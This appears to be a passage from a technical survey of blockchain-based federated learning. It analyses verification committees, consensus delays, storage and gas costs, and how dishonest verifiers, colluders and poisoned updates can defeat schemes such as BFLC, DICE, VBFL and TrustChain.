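BFLC uses an ordinary consensus procedure in addition to the committee's scoring. Li and colleagues ran it on FISCO, a permissioned blockchain that uses PBFT to agree on its blocks. The number of members needed to disrupt the scoring therefore differs from the number needed to disrupt block agreement. If the 18 committee members in the attack experiments had also run PBFT, it would have taken about half of them to get a bad update accepted, because the score is a median, but only six to stop the chain, because the other 12 could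 not have reached a quorum of 13.

### DICE: committees mainly for disputes

In most of these designs, each verifying worker has to test every update, which becomes impractical for large models. *DICE* reports that checking updates to BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million parameters, took between 18 and 170 gigabytes of graphics memory, depending on the number of trainers. DICE therefore splits up the checking and has a committee vote on only some of the pieces.

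The tasks form a tree. With four trainers, the tree has seven tasks. Four at the bottom each check one update, two above them each combine a pair of accepted updates, and the root task combines the two results. For large models, DICE may also divide the model into slices, each with its own tree.

Each verifying worker does some of the tasks. For each one, it publishes a fingerprint, which is a hash of the result, and a commitment, which is a hash of the result together with the worker's own address. A lazy worker can copy another worker's fingerprint, but it cannot produce a matching commitment with its own address unless it knows the full result. The workers reveal the full results only after they have agreed on the fingerprints.

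If all the fingerprints for a lower task match, the smart contract accepts the result without a vote. If two differ, the task is in dispute. The contract then withdraws the accepted results for that task and every task above it, and a committee is drawn at random. Workers with more stake tend to have more votes. Before voting, members must do the disputed task and all the tasks below it. To be accepted, a fingerprint needs more than half of the expected number of committee votes. The root task has a committee from the start, because otherwise malicious workers could get forged results accepted before anyone had done the work.

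Suppose two workers disagree on whether T3's update passed. The committee votes on that check. If the result changes, the workers recompute the combination of T3 and T4 and the root task. The other three checks and the combination of T1 and T2 stay the same.

Workers might provoke disputes on purpose, to gain time to do more tasks and earn more. To make this unprofitable, DICE burns part of the stake of any worker whose fingerprint loses the vote:

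penalty = base penalty + (tasks affected by disputes / all tasks) × the round's reward for verifying workers

If that reward is 700 tokens and the dispute affects one of the seven tasks, the penalty is the base amount plus 100 tokens. A worker or a group of colluders could gain at most 100 tokens from the dispute, so they always lose money.

A wrong result could still get through if no honest worker repeats the task. To guard against this, DICE requires a minimum number of workers to each do enough randomly selected tasks. The more tasks each worker does, the fewer workers the system needs. For a system with 100 trainers and 199 tasks, DICE recommends seven tasks per worker. By its formulas, keeping the chance of missing a given task below one in a trillion then requires at least 2,316 verifying workers, 1,930 of whom must do their seven tasks. If each worker did 50 tasks, 288 workers would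 be enough.

DICE's recommended setting requires at least 13,510 tasks per round, while a PBFT committee of ten that tested every update would run 1,000 tests. DICE lowers the work for each participant but makes the total far higher, and few federated learning projects have thousands of verifying workers.

The security proof also assumes that honest workers hold more than two-thirds of the stake and get identical results. If two graphics cards round numbers differently, an honest worker could start a dispute, lose the vote and pay the penalty. All workers use validation data and thresholds from the model's requester, who DICE assumes has no reason to cheat. So, as in Proof-of-Verifying, the vote shows only that everyone ran the requester's test correctly.

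### Who combines the accepted updates

In Proof-of-Verifying, as in VBFL, each trainer averages the accepted updates itself. In BFLC and BlockDFL, a few participants combine them for everyone. *A Systematic Survey of Blockchained Federated Learning* concludes that both approaches effectively decentralise the work, but this is true of the second only if someone checks the participants who combine the updates, as in the audits that Hallaji and colleagues propose.

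Recalculating the average catches arithmetic errors but not a wrong choice of updates. If a leader leaves out trainer C, like the dishonest server in the first example, anyone who averages A and B will get the same result. To catch the leader, the others need a list of accepted updates that was made before the leader began combining them. In BFLC, the update blocks provide this list because they come before the model block. In DICE, the root of the tree depends on every check below it, so leaving out C would change the fingerprint.

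If participants compare hashes of the combined model, they also have to add the updates in the same order, because rounding can make the result depend on the order. A fixed tree like DICE's ensures they do. In VBFL, each device keeps its own result and nobody compares hashes, so small rounding differences don't matter.

### Training as the contest

Proof of work uses a lot of electricity to solve puzzles that serve no other purpose. *Proof of Federated Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing the puzzle with model training. Block producers in payment networks already work in pools that share computing power and rewards, and a pool resembles a federated learning group with the pool manager as the server.

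In one system, people who need a model submit tasks to a platform, which picks the task with the highest reward. Until the platform's deadline, the members of each pool train on their data and send encrypted updates to its manager, who decrypts and combines them. Each manager then publishes a block whose header contains the task, the accuracy of the pool's model and the information needed to verify it. Other nodes check the accuracy, and the pool with the best model gets the reward and the right to add its block.

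The check is difficult because the requester wants to keep the test data private and the pools want to keep their models secret. If a pool published its model before the contest ended, a competitor could submit a slightly altered copy. Qu and colleagues therefore make the predictions under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. They compare the predictions with the right answers through secure two-party computation, in which neither side sees the other's input. Pools could also leak any training data they buy. Training on encrypted data would prevent this, but one existing method takes nearly 57 hours to train for two epochs on encrypted MNIST images. Qu and colleagues instead make data cheaper and easier to get for pools with a good record of not leaking it.

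The system still needs the platform to choose tasks and set deadlines. *A Platform-Free Proof of Federated Learning Consensus Mechanism for Sustainable Blockchains* (2022) moves these functions onto the chain, where smart contracts rank the models and pay the rewards.

Training lacks some of the properties that make the puzzle useful. A puzzle solution belongs to one particular block, because changing any entry changes the hash, but a good model would be just as good attached to a different block. The network can also adjust the puzzle's difficulty to control how often blocks appear, whereas nobody knows in advance how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. The platform-free design leaves adjusting the difficulty and guaranteeing that models aren't reused to future work.

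The contest also selects the block without evaluating individual updates, so a pool can win even if some of its members sent bad ones, as long as its combined model scores best. Chen and colleagues criticise the original proposal for not addressing poisoning.

Rangwala and colleagues describe a hybrid that keeps the puzzle but makes it easier for producers with better models. The hash has to fall below

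target × e^(−αL)

where L is the producer's training loss and α controls how much the loss matters. With α = 1, a producer with a loss of 0.1 needs about a ninth as many guesses as one with a loss of 2.3. However, the loss comes from the producer's own data, so a few easy or invented examples could lower it cheaply.

In another variant, proof of quality, each participant tests its own model on a shared validation set and signs the score. The participant with the highest verified score leads the round and combines the updates, and the others approve the result by Byzantine-fault-tolerant voting. The signature only shows who reported the score, so someone has to run the model again to check that the score is correct.

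Sokhankhosh and Rouhani (2024), in *Proof-of-Collaborative-Learning*, object that Qu and colleagues' pools each train separately and don't share the winning model, which gives early winners an advantage. In their own system, all producers train the same global model and several win each round:

1. Each producer trains on its data and submits a hash of its model, along with some test records without the answers.
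2. The producers predict the answers for each other's test records. The deadline leaves just enough time to run the model.
3. Each producer compares the predictions with its own answers and ranks the others by loss. If two are equally accurate, the faster one ranks higher.
4. A smart contract adds up the votes and picks the top K producers.
5. An aggregator checks that the winners' models match their hashes and averages them. The winners' transactions go into the next block.

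Sokhankhosh and Rouhani tested this with ten producers and five winners per round on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Five producers had four times as much data as the others. They tended to win the early rounds, but the producers with less data won more rounds overall. In another run, two malicious producers won no rounds. They set all their model's parameters to zero, made predictions by looking up similar training examples, and ranked the others in reverse order.

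This attack was easy to stop because the predictions were poor. The procedure does not check that the predictions came from the model whose hash a producer submits. A malicious producer could train a good model to make the predictions and submit the hash of a poisoned one. It could then win on the good predictions, and the poisoned model would match the submitted hash when the aggregator checked it. The reward would encourage this, since it grows with the distance between the winner's parameters and those of the global model.

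The published algorithm also computes the hashes with MD5, and attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. A producer might prepare a good and a poisoned model with the same hash and swap them afterwards, even if the aggregator ran the submitted model to check the predictions. A modern hash function such as SHA-256 would prevent the swap, and rerunning the winning models on the test records would catch a producer that made its predictions with a different model.

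## Delays and costs of putting verification on a chain

Sending updates to verifying workers, waiting for a block and sending that block to everyone takes longer than exchanging one model and one update with a server. The extra time depends mostly on the size of the model, and several published estimates assume very small models.

### The seven steps of a BlockFL round

Kim and colleagues divided a round of BlockFL, their proof-of-work design, into seven steps and estimated the delay of each. In the table, N is the number of block producers and λ is the rate at which each solves the puzzle.

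| Step | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | Each trainer trains on its own data | Size of its data ÷ processor speed |
| 2. Upload | It sends its update to a randomly chosen producer | Size of the update ÷ link speed |
| 3. Cross-verification | Producers exchange updates, check them and fill their candidate blocks | Until the block is full or a waiting time, T_wait, runs out |
| 4. Block generation | Producers race to solve the puzzle | Random; 1 / (λN) on average |
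| 5. Propagation | The winner sends its block to the other producers | Size of the block ÷ link speed |
| 6. Download | Each trainer downloads the block from its producer | Size of the block ÷ link speed |
| 7. Combination | Each trainer computes the new global model | Size of all updates ÷ processor speed |

The simulation has ten trainers and ten producers, with radio links that carry about 1 megabit per second. An update is only 5 kilobits, enough for about 156 parameters, so uploading it takes 5 milliseconds. Sending a block takes about a quarter of a second, mostly because of its 200-kilobit header.

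Each update to the classifier with 1.66 million parameters is 53 megabits. Over the same links, uploading one update would take 51 seconds, and sending a block with ten of them would take 8.5 minutes. Each round includes the 8.5-minute delay twice, in steps 5 and 6, and the exchange in step 3 would take nearly as long.

Kim and colleagues also assume that checking an update takes no time. This is reasonable for BlockFL, whose producers only compare the claimed number of examples with the computing time, but most other designs have to run a model or compare millions of parameters.

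### The best block rate

An easier puzzle shortens the wait for a block but causes more forks. Another producer may solve the puzzle before the winner's block reaches it. In BlockFL, each producer that receives a block reports whether it has seen a fork. If there is a fork, the round starts again from step 1.

The puzzle has no memory, so a producer that has been guessing for a minute is no closer to a solution than one that has just started. The chance that a given producer finds nothing in t seconds is e^(−λt). To avoid a fork, every other producer has to find nothing until the block reaches it. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of a fork:

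p_fork = 1 − e^(−λ · ΣT_bp)

where ΣT_bp is the sum of the propagation delays to the other producers. Kim and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, which would make the probability negative. Cui, Su and Zhou (2022), in *A Fast Blockchain-based Federated Learning Framework with Compressed Communications*, derive it with the sign.

Since each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − p_fork, a round needs 1 / (1 − p_fork) attempts on average, which equals e^(λ · ΣT_bp). Each attempt consists of the waiting time (which covers steps 1 to 3), the race and the propagation. If T_bp stands for the total propagation delay, the expected time before the download is

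E = (T_wait + T_bp + 1 / (λN)) · e^(λ · T_bp)

Kim and colleagues omit T_bp from the brackets in one intermediate formula, but their final result requires it. Using the total delay in the brackets slightly overstates the time if the producers receive the block in parallel.

The first factor falls as λ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate:

N · T_bp · (T_wait + T_bp) · λ² + T_bp · λ − 1 = 0

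With ten producers, a waiting time of 10 seconds and a total propagation delay of 2 seconds, this becomes 240λ² + 2λ = 1, which gives λ ≈ 0.06. Each producer working alone would solve the puzzle about once every 17 seconds, and the first of the ten would solve it in 1.7 seconds on average.

| Rate per producer, per second | Average wait for a solution | Chance of a fork | Expected time before download |
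|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 (a tenth of the best) | 16.5 s | 1% | 28.9 s |
| 0.03 (half) | 3.3 s | 6% | 16.3 s |
| 0.06 (best) | 1.7 s | 11% | 15.4 s |
| 0.12 (double) | 0.8 s | 22% | 16.3 s |
| 0.6 (ten times the best) | 0.2 s | 70% | 40.8 s |

Halving or doubling the rate adds about a second, so the producers don't need the exact best value. If they are unsure, a harder puzzle is safer than an easier one. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the best time from the formula was at most 1.5% longer than the true minimum.

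A fork doesn't make the trainers' updates any worse, so restarting from step 1 is wasteful. In Cui and colleagues' system, the producers repeat only the race and the propagation. With the numbers above, this raises the best rate to about 0.135 and the chance of a fork to 24%, but reduces the expected time to 13.6 seconds.

### Forks that nobody repairs

BlockFL can restart because its producers report forks to each other. On an ordinary proof-of-work chain, the trainers use the latest block their producer has. Wilhelmi, Afraz and colleagues (2023), in *The Implications of Decentralization in Blockchained Federated Learning*, simulated how this affects the model, with ten producers and up to 100 trainers working at their own pace. Each producer combined up to ten updates and put only the resulting global model in its block.

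The experiments compared links of 1 and 100 megabits per second and average block intervals of 1, 10 and 60 seconds. The harder task was to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with a 2.3-megabit model, which takes over two seconds to cross the slower link. If the ten producers have equal computing power, the formula above gives a fork probability for this model on that link of 88% with a block every second, 19% with one every 10 seconds and 3% with one every 60 seconds.

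In the simulation's worst case, the fork probability was about 80%, and the final model was up to 30 percentage points less accurate than with fast links. With 60 seconds between blocks, the accuracy loss stayed below 5 points. For handwritten digits, which need a smaller model, 10 seconds between blocks was a good compromise.

Slow blocks also cause delays, as updates queue up and are out of date by the time a producer combines them. These outdated updates did much less harm than the forks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was very similar with 10-second and 60-second blocks, although updates waited far longer with the 60-second blocks. Wilhelmi and colleagues warn that this result may not hold if the data change over time, as traffic patterns do.

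### Chains that vote

A consortium of companies can avoid forks altogether by voting on blocks with PBFT. Ren and Yan estimate the time this takes as

T = b / (μ − a) + 2 · (2f / a + (2f + 1) / μ)

where b is the number of updates in a block, f is the number of malicious members the group can withstand, a is the rate at which updates arrive and μ is the rate at which a member can process them. The first term is the delay while the leader collects and orders the updates, and the second covers the two rounds of votes. With four members, 100 updates per block and a processing rate of 300 per second, the best arrival rate is 50 per second and a block takes half a second.

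Ren and Yan conclude that the wait for ordering is the bottleneck. Their formula came within 3.1% of another group's results for Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain, at 50 to 250 transactions per second. But it assumes that votes arrive at the same rate as updates. In federated learning, updates come in once per round, and the votes on a block follow within moments. If four companies each sent one update per minute, the formula would put the wait for votes at a full minute, which is far too long.

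Voting takes many more messages as the group grows. In PBFT's three phases, n members send each other 2n(n − 1) messages, which is 180 for ten members and 19,800 for a hundred. This is manageable as long as the messages contain only hashes and signatures. *Fantastyc* (Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2024) cites a throughput of about 430 transactions per second and a delay of 3.45 seconds for Tendermint, a voting-based system, with 128 nodes. A round with 20 updates and five votes on each produces 120 transactions, so a chain like this has plenty of room for the votes, but the model files are much harder to fit.

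### The cost of checking

A committee of Q members, as in BFLC, runs P × Q tests for P trainers, compared with (P + Q)² if everyone checks everyone. The difference grows quickly with the number of participants, and so does the data they have to send each other before testing. The figures in the table are for the model with 1.66 million parameters.

| Participants | Tests, committee of 5 | Tests, everyone checks everyone | Data sent, committee of 5 | Data sent, everyone checks everyone |
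|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 400 | 0.5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 200 | 975 | 40,000 | 6.5 GB | 265 GB |

In the larger network, each of the five committee members would have 195 updates to check. PoCQ spreads the load by giving each update its own small set of verifying workers, so a worker checks about five updates however large the network is. Abed and colleagues timed this with the same size of model on a modest graphics card, where training took about 3.6 seconds per node and round:

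| Method | Checking updates | Whole protocol, without training | Added to training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 125 ms | 296 ms | 8% |
| LBFL | 253 ms | 308 ms | 9% |
| VBFL | 1,530 ms | 1,611 ms | 45% |

PoCQ checks updates twice as fast as LBFL but loses most of that advantage because it verifies more signatures, which takes 171 milliseconds compared with LBFL's 55. It has more signatures because trainers must commit to their updates before revealing them.

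The figure for VBFL is probably too high, because Abed and colleagues had each verifying worker retrain the updates it received. Five epochs took 3.6 seconds, so the single epoch that the original design requires would take about 0.7 seconds, plus the time to test the updates.

The times in the table cover only computing. A PoCQ worker that checks five updates must first download 33 megabytes, which takes 27 seconds at 10 megabits per second. That is far longer than any check in the table, and longer than the training. Whoever combines the accepted updates also has to receive all of them, so the small committees don't remove that download.

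When the model is tiny, the tests can be the bottleneck. In *DFL* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2023), each node sends its model to a few neighbours, which test it on their own data and return signed receipts with the accuracy. Each node stores its receipts in its own blockchain, so no node has to wait for the whole network to agree on a block.

Tian and colleagues ran four nodes that trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits. One node's processor time went on the following tasks:

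| Task | Processor time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testing other nodes' models | 1,944 s | 70% |
| Testing its own model | 455 s | 16% |
| Sending models and gathering confirmations | 343 s | 12% |
| Blockchain work | 36 s | 1% |

This experiment ran with graphics cards switched off, and the tests would take a smaller share if they were used. The paper also claims that DFL's blockchain part takes a tenth as long as that of BAFFLE, a system on a private Ethereum network. The comparison is weak because it matches processor time on two to four nodes with elapsed time on 16 to 128 nodes, and the models differ.

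DFL is fast partly because its nodes don't keep a common record. They end up with different models of similar accuracy, and each node rates its neighbours separately. In simulations with ten nodes, a reputation rule stopped attackers from spreading random models when the data were IID, but not when they were non-IID. Tian and colleagues leave better rules to future work.

### Where to keep the updates

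A block holding 20 updates to the 1.66-million-parameter model takes up 133 megabytes, and every node stores every block. For BERT-Large, the language model in DICE's experiments, a block would be 27 gigabytes.

The usual remedy is to put only a hash of each update on the chain and keep the files elsewhere. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, whatever the size of the model. PoCQ's blocks also hold the votes and the size of each layer's change, but they still take up only some kilobytes.

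A hash on the chain is useful only if someone still has the file, and IPFS doesn't oblige anyone to keep it. A trainer could show its update to the verifying workers, collect the reward and then delete the update. Nobody could then repeat the tests or recompute the average, even though the record on the chain was intact.

Fantastyc deals with this by having servers sign for each file. With seven servers, of which up to three may be malicious, a round works as follows:

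1. Each trainer sends its update to all seven servers.
2. A server checks that the trainer is on the list for this round and that the format is right. It sends the file to a group of storage nodes and its signed hash to the other servers.
3. Four signatures on the same hash form a proof. At least one of the four servers is honest, so at least one honest server has checked the file and sent it to storage.
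4. Once enough updates have proofs, a server writes the list of proofs to the chain in a single transaction. The first valid list counts, so all servers combine the same updates.
5. Each server takes the median of every parameter and sends the result to the others, who sign it if it is close enough to their own. With four signatures, the trainers can safely download the model from storage.

Only one storage node needs to be honest, because an altered file no longer matches its hash. But Boitier and colleagues assume that honest storage nodes keep files forever. The signatures show that a server sent the file to storage, but they don't guarantee that anyone will keep it. A consortium of hospitals could make this a contractual duty, while an open network would have to pay someone to do it. Keeping every file also conflicts with privacy. Files stored outside the chain can be deleted, but then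 nobody can audit those rounds.

The servers' check in step 2 does not assess the quality of updates, which is left to the median. In a test with 50 trainers per round, 20 of whom reversed and enlarged their updates, the median reached 94.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 10% for plain averaging. With 30 malicious trainers, the median also failed.

To measure delays, Boitier and colleagues placed servers in up to four regions of the world and sent files of 12 megabytes, the size of their model when packed for sending. They calculated the time for 500 rounds, which doesn't seem to include the training itself:

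| Trainers per round | One server | 4 servers | 16 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 2.4 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 50 | 3.4 hours | 5 hours | 13 hours |
| 100 | 6.7 hours | 9.4 hours | 15.3 hours |

With 50 trainers, four servers took about one and a half times as long as a single server and can withstand one malicious server. Sixteen servers took nearly four times as long, about 96 seconds per round. The delay grew mainly because the servers send each other their combined models. The time to add a block didn't depend on the size of the model, and voting took very little time. Beyond 16 servers, the machines ran out of resources and delays rose sharply.

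The model reached 95% accuracy after 37 rounds, which took about an hour with 16 servers. A group that can accept rounds of a minute or two could use such a system today with a model of this size.

### Sending less

Keeping files off the chain saves storage, but participants still have to send them. To send less data, Cui and colleagues have each trainer share only the k largest parameter changes and their positions. The trainer keeps track of the changes it left out and corrects for them in later rounds.

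For the model with 1.66 million parameters, a parameter's position takes 21 bits and its change takes 32. Sending only the largest 1% of changes therefore takes about 110 kilobytes per update instead of 6.65 megabytes, and 20 such updates would take about 2.2 megabytes.

In simulations with 50 trainers and 50 producers, Cui and colleagues reduced traffic by 95–98% or training time by 90–95%, compared with the same system without compression. The models had only about 110,000 to 120,000 parameters. Sending too little makes each round less useful, so Cui and colleagues choose k, which sets how much is sent, together with the block rate to get the best model within a fixed time.

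Compression works poorly with some tests for bad updates. If each trainer reports only 1% of the parameters, most parameters will have changes reported by only a few trainers, so the median change will be zero. A rule like Fantastyc's would then discard almost everything the trainers had learned. Boitier and colleagues list compression as future work, and they would probably need a different rule for combining updates.

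### Fees on public chains

On a permissioned chain, members pay for their own computers. On a public chain such as Ethereum, they also pay a fee for each transaction. Ethereum measures the work of processing a transaction in units called gas. The price of gas rises and falls with demand and is given in gwei, or billionths of an ether (ETH), the chain's currency.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) presents a system in which a smart contract checks each hospital's credentials before it records the hash of its update. Ten hospitals used 47.4 million gas over 100 rounds. At 20 gwei and $3,000 per ETH, that is about $28 per round, which the paper describes as too expensive for routine training. The fee is the same for a small model and a large one.

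Other contracts use very different amounts of gas for similar work. In *Trust and Resilience in Federated Learning Through Smart Contracts Enabled Decentralized Systems* (2024), recording the hash of one participant's parameters took 1.39 million gas on average, about 30 times as much as in the hospital system. *SettleFL* (2026) reduces the cost of paying out rewards to a fixed amount per round, however many trainers there are. The table converts these figures into dollars at the same prices. The last row assumes Ethereum's basic charge of 20,000 gas for every 32 new bytes in a contract's storage.

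| What happens on the chain | Gas | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one hash, *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* | 47,400 | $2.84 |
| Recording one hash, *Trust and Resilience in Federated Learning Through Smart Contracts Enabled Decentralized Systems* | 1,390,000 | $83 |
| One round of rewards, *SettleFL*, cheaper version | 63,000 | $3.78 |
| One round of rewards, *SettleFL*, with a proof every round | 281,000 | $17 |
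| Storing one update with 1.66 million parameters | 4.2 billion | $250,000 |

Storing whole models in a public chain's contracts is impractical. *Blockchain-based Framework for Scalable and Incentivized Federated Learning* (2025) measured the gas for submitting and combining models in a contract and reached this conclusion for models with 100,000 parameters or more. Registering participants and paying rewards cost the same at any model size.

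Networks that settle their transactions on Ethereum charge much lower fees than Ethereum itself. The hospital system also ran on a test version of one of them, Arbitrum, where the median confirmation time was 1.2 seconds. At a gas price of 0.1 gwei, the gas for a round with ten hospitals would cost about 14 cents.

Which design is cheapest also depends on how long the training runs. *SettleFL* compares its design with StateFL, which uses 456,000 gas per participant, apparently for the whole run. With ten participants, StateFL would use 4.56 million gas, so *SettleFL*'s cheaper version uses less gas only if the training takes no more than about 72 rounds.

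## Dishonest verifying workers and how they are caught

Designs that send each update to a small committee save a lot of computing and traffic, but they give a few participants a lot of power. Nearly all of them assume most verifying workers are honest. BFLC needs an honest majority because it takes the median score, VBFL needs one because it counts votes, and in a PBFT committee more than two-thirds of the members have to be honest. Papers usually state the assumption for the whole network, but a dishonest minority of the network can be a majority on a committee of five.

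### BFLC's honest first committee

Li and colleagues argue that BFLC only has to choose its first committee correctly, because each later committee consists of trainers whose updates the previous committee accepted.

Electing committee members by score is meant to keep malicious nodes out, but attackers can get around this by training honestly until they hold more than half of the seats. They can then keep control by giving other attackers high scores and everyone else low ones, which stops honest nodes from regaining a majority. BFLC doesn't let members serve twice in a row, but this hardly helps. With 8 malicious nodes among 20 and a committee of 5, at least 3 malicious nodes are always off the committee, and they can take 3 of the 5 seats in the next round.

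Li and colleagues point out that old models stay on the chain, so the group can go back to one after an attack. But someone would first have to notice the attack, and the scores on the chain would look normal.

Colluders can also influence the election before they have a majority. Suppose three honest members score an update at 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90. If two colluders both give it 1.00, the median is 0.90. If they both give it 0, the median is 0.86. Two members out of five can therefore put an ally 0.04 ahead of an equally good rival, which could easily decide who gets a seat if the top scorers form the next committee.

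### How often a minority gets most of the seats

Li and colleagues calculate the chance that patient attackers take control of a random committee. For 1,000 active nodes, they conclude that this chance is noticeably above zero only if more than 50% of the nodes are malicious. They compare this to proof of work, where an attacker needs 51% of the computing power.

The small case gives a very different answer. If a committee of 5 comes from 20 nodes, 8 of them malicious, there are 15,504 possible committees. To count those with at least three malicious members, write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b nodes out of a:

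C(8,3) · C(12,2) + C(8,4) · C(12,1) + C(8,5) = 56 · 66 + 70 · 12 + 56 = 4,592

If 8 of 20 nodes (40%) are malicious and five are drawn at random to verify updates, the chance of a malicious majority among the five is 4,592 / 15,504, or about 30%. With a new random draw every round, the chance of at least one malicious majority is 65% after three rounds and 97% after ten.

The difference comes from the size of the committee, and the size of the network hardly matters:

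| Nodes | Malicious | Committee | Malicious majority in one round | At least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 0.9% | 59% |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 3.2% | 96% |
| 20 | 8 | 5 | 30% | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 400 | 5 | 32% | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 400 | 21 | 17% | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 400 | 101 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 201 | About 1 in 1,500 | 6% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion is roughly right for committees of several hundred, but few federated learning projects could run one that large. Their experiments used a committee of 18 out of 90 active devices. If 36 of the 90 were malicious, a random draw would give them at least ten seats in about 11% of rounds. The attackers sent random noise from the beginning, so the results don't show how well BFLC handles attackers who behave honestly at first.

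The odds are worse for PBFT, which fails with fewer malicious members. According to Rangwala and colleagues, BlockDFL tries to make this kind of voting scale by using a small random committee. A committee of seven can withstand only two malicious members. If 4 of 20 nodes are malicious, a random committee of seven would include three or more of them in about 10% of rounds.

### VBFL's vote-flipping test

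Bad-mouthing means voting against honest updates to harm whoever submitted them. A hospital could do this to push a rival out of the project or collect more of the rewards. Chen and colleagues tested something similar in the VBFL run where the three malicious devices also flipped their votes. Accuracy barely changed, and they conclude that a few malicious verifying workers in a round do not disrupt the process.

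The test was easy to pass, because three attackers can outvote the honest verifying workers only if all three are verifying in the same round. With a random draw this rarely happens, and when it does, the attackers could reject every honest update and waste the round, but none of them is left to train and send a poisoned update. Two attackers verify together in about 13% of rounds, and they could do more damage if an honest verifying worker mistakenly voted with them to approve the third attacker's poisoned update. With eight attackers, three could hold the majority while the other five sent poisoned updates.

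VBFL also cannot catch a dishonest voter, because it blacklists only trainers and nobody else can repeat a test on the voter's private data.

### Lazy verifying workers and false identities

Verifying workers may cheat to avoid the work. If 3 of 20 devices are malicious, a VBFL verifying worker that votes Positive on everything will be right about 85% of the time and collect the full reward without running any tests. It could also wait for the other votes and copy the majority.

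Two participants can trade votes by agreeing to score each other's updates highly whenever one of them is on the committee. This is hard to tell from honest approval. BFLC distributes rewards according to the scores, so the trade benefits both participants even if their updates are good.

False identities make all of these attacks easier. If a network has 12 honest nodes, one person who registers eight more creates the 30% case above. BFLC's managers prevent this by checking each device before it joins. On an open network, voting power can depend on deposits, as in *DICE*, so splitting 1,000 tokens among ten accounts adds no voting power. Deposits only limit attackers who have less money than the honest participants.

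### When the aggregator turns malicious

A participant that combines the updates for everyone can do more harm than any single voter, since it can ignore the votes and publish whatever model it likes. Hallaji and colleagues designed TrustChain for this case. A round goes as follows:

1. A smart contract scores the candidates on the last 15 rounds. A candidate's score is high if its own updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the global models that followed, and recent rounds count more. The top scorer becomes the aggregator.
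2. The aggregator combines the updates and submits the new global model.
3. A second contract takes the median of the trainers' updates and measures how strongly the new model depends on it. The measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is near zero for unrelated sets of numbers and larger for related ones.
4. If the HSIC is below a threshold, the contract rejects the model, bars the aggregator for several rounds and starts a new selection. The threshold is the lowest value from the last 15 rounds minus half the standard deviation of those values.

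Hallaji and colleagues tested TrustChain for 1,000 rounds with 100 participants, of whom 5% to 20% were malicious and used four kinds of poisoning. Accuracy with TrustChain was slightly lower than with an aggregator known to be honest, but it was noticeably lower without TrustChain, especially when many participants were malicious.

However, they assumed that the first 50 rounds were free of attacks, so the threshold started from clean values. Attackers could also lower it gradually. If the lowest recent value is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the threshold is 0.785. A slightly poisoned model with a value of 0.79 passes, and 0.79 becomes the new lowest value, which lowers the threshold for the next round.

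HSIC is also an odd choice of test because, as usually calculated, its value doesn't change if every parameter changes sign. An aggregator could therefore publish the exact negative of the correct model and pass. The sign-flipping attack in the experiments reversed the training steps rather than the model's parameters.

A simpler audit would work better here. TrustChain stores the trainers' updates on the chain and combines them with a fixed rule, the trimmed mean, so every node could repeat the calculation and reject any result that differs. This would take about as much computation as the median that the contract already calculates.

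### Random draws and commitments

The first defence against capture is to stop anyone choosing their own verifying workers. Several systems calculate the assignment from the previous block's hash, as Biscotti does for its roles, so anyone can check that the right workers voted.

But whoever produced the previous block had some control over its hash. Changing the timestamp or leaving out one vote gives a completely different hash, which takes a tiny fraction of a second to calculate. A malicious producer can therefore try several versions of its block and publish the one that gives it the best assignment. In the case with a 30% chance of capture per draw, ten tries give a 97% chance of finding a captured committee. Designers can prevent this by using a random number that the producer can't vary, such as one with a single valid value for each secret key and round.

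DICE's commitments, which include the worker's own address, stop verifying workers from copying each other. If the commitment is to a simple vote, the worker also has to add a secret random number and reveal it later. Otherwise, anyone could hash "Positive" and "Negative" with the worker's address and see which one matches the commitment.

A worker can still commit and then refuse to reveal. DICE sets a time limit for each stage, after which any active participant can have the contract end the task. The model's requester then decides whether to start again or keep the model trained so far. The time limit avoids a deadlock, but could let a few workers stop a training run by refusing to reveal.

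Commitments to updates catch exact copies, but not copies with small changes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain*, proposed a hidden watermark to detect these. Each participant adds a secret sequence of small random numbers to its update. To check another participant's update, it multiplies each parameter by the matching number in its own sequence and adds up the results. If the update is unrelated, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel out. If it is a copy, the total is large, even if the copier has added noise.

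In Ma and colleagues' experiments with 20 participants, 30% of whom copied, accuracy fell by about 20%, and the watermark recovered most of the loss. It identified 93% to almost 100% of the copiers, and stronger watermarks worked better. But a participant could frame another by waiting to see the updates and then making up a sequence that matches both its own update and the victim's. To prevent this, they would require participants to publish a hash of the sequence along with the update.

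### Deposits

A deposit makes cheating expensive if the network can catch it. Suppose cheating gains g tokens if it succeeds and costs the deposit d if it fails, and the chance of being caught is p. Cheating loses money on average if

p · d > (1 − p) · g

If the network catches one cheat in ten, the deposit must be more than nine times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. Ma and colleagues' system takes a deposit from each trainer and returns it if the results are trustworthy, but the paper doesn't give the amount.

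The rule that decides who loses a deposit matters more than the size of the deposit. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) decides this by majority vote. Voters deposit tokens, test the combined update on their own data, and vote to accept or reject it. Those in the majority get their deposits back and share the minority's. If the majority rejects the update, the trainers lose their deposits too.

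Dong and colleagues define a dishonest vote by what the voter knows, for example approving an update it knows is poisoned. A smart contract cannot check what a voter knows, only whether its vote agrees with the majority. A hospital that honestly rejects a model for failing on its unusual patients therefore loses its deposit if the majority accepts the model, while a voter that always accepts makes money as long as most updates are good.

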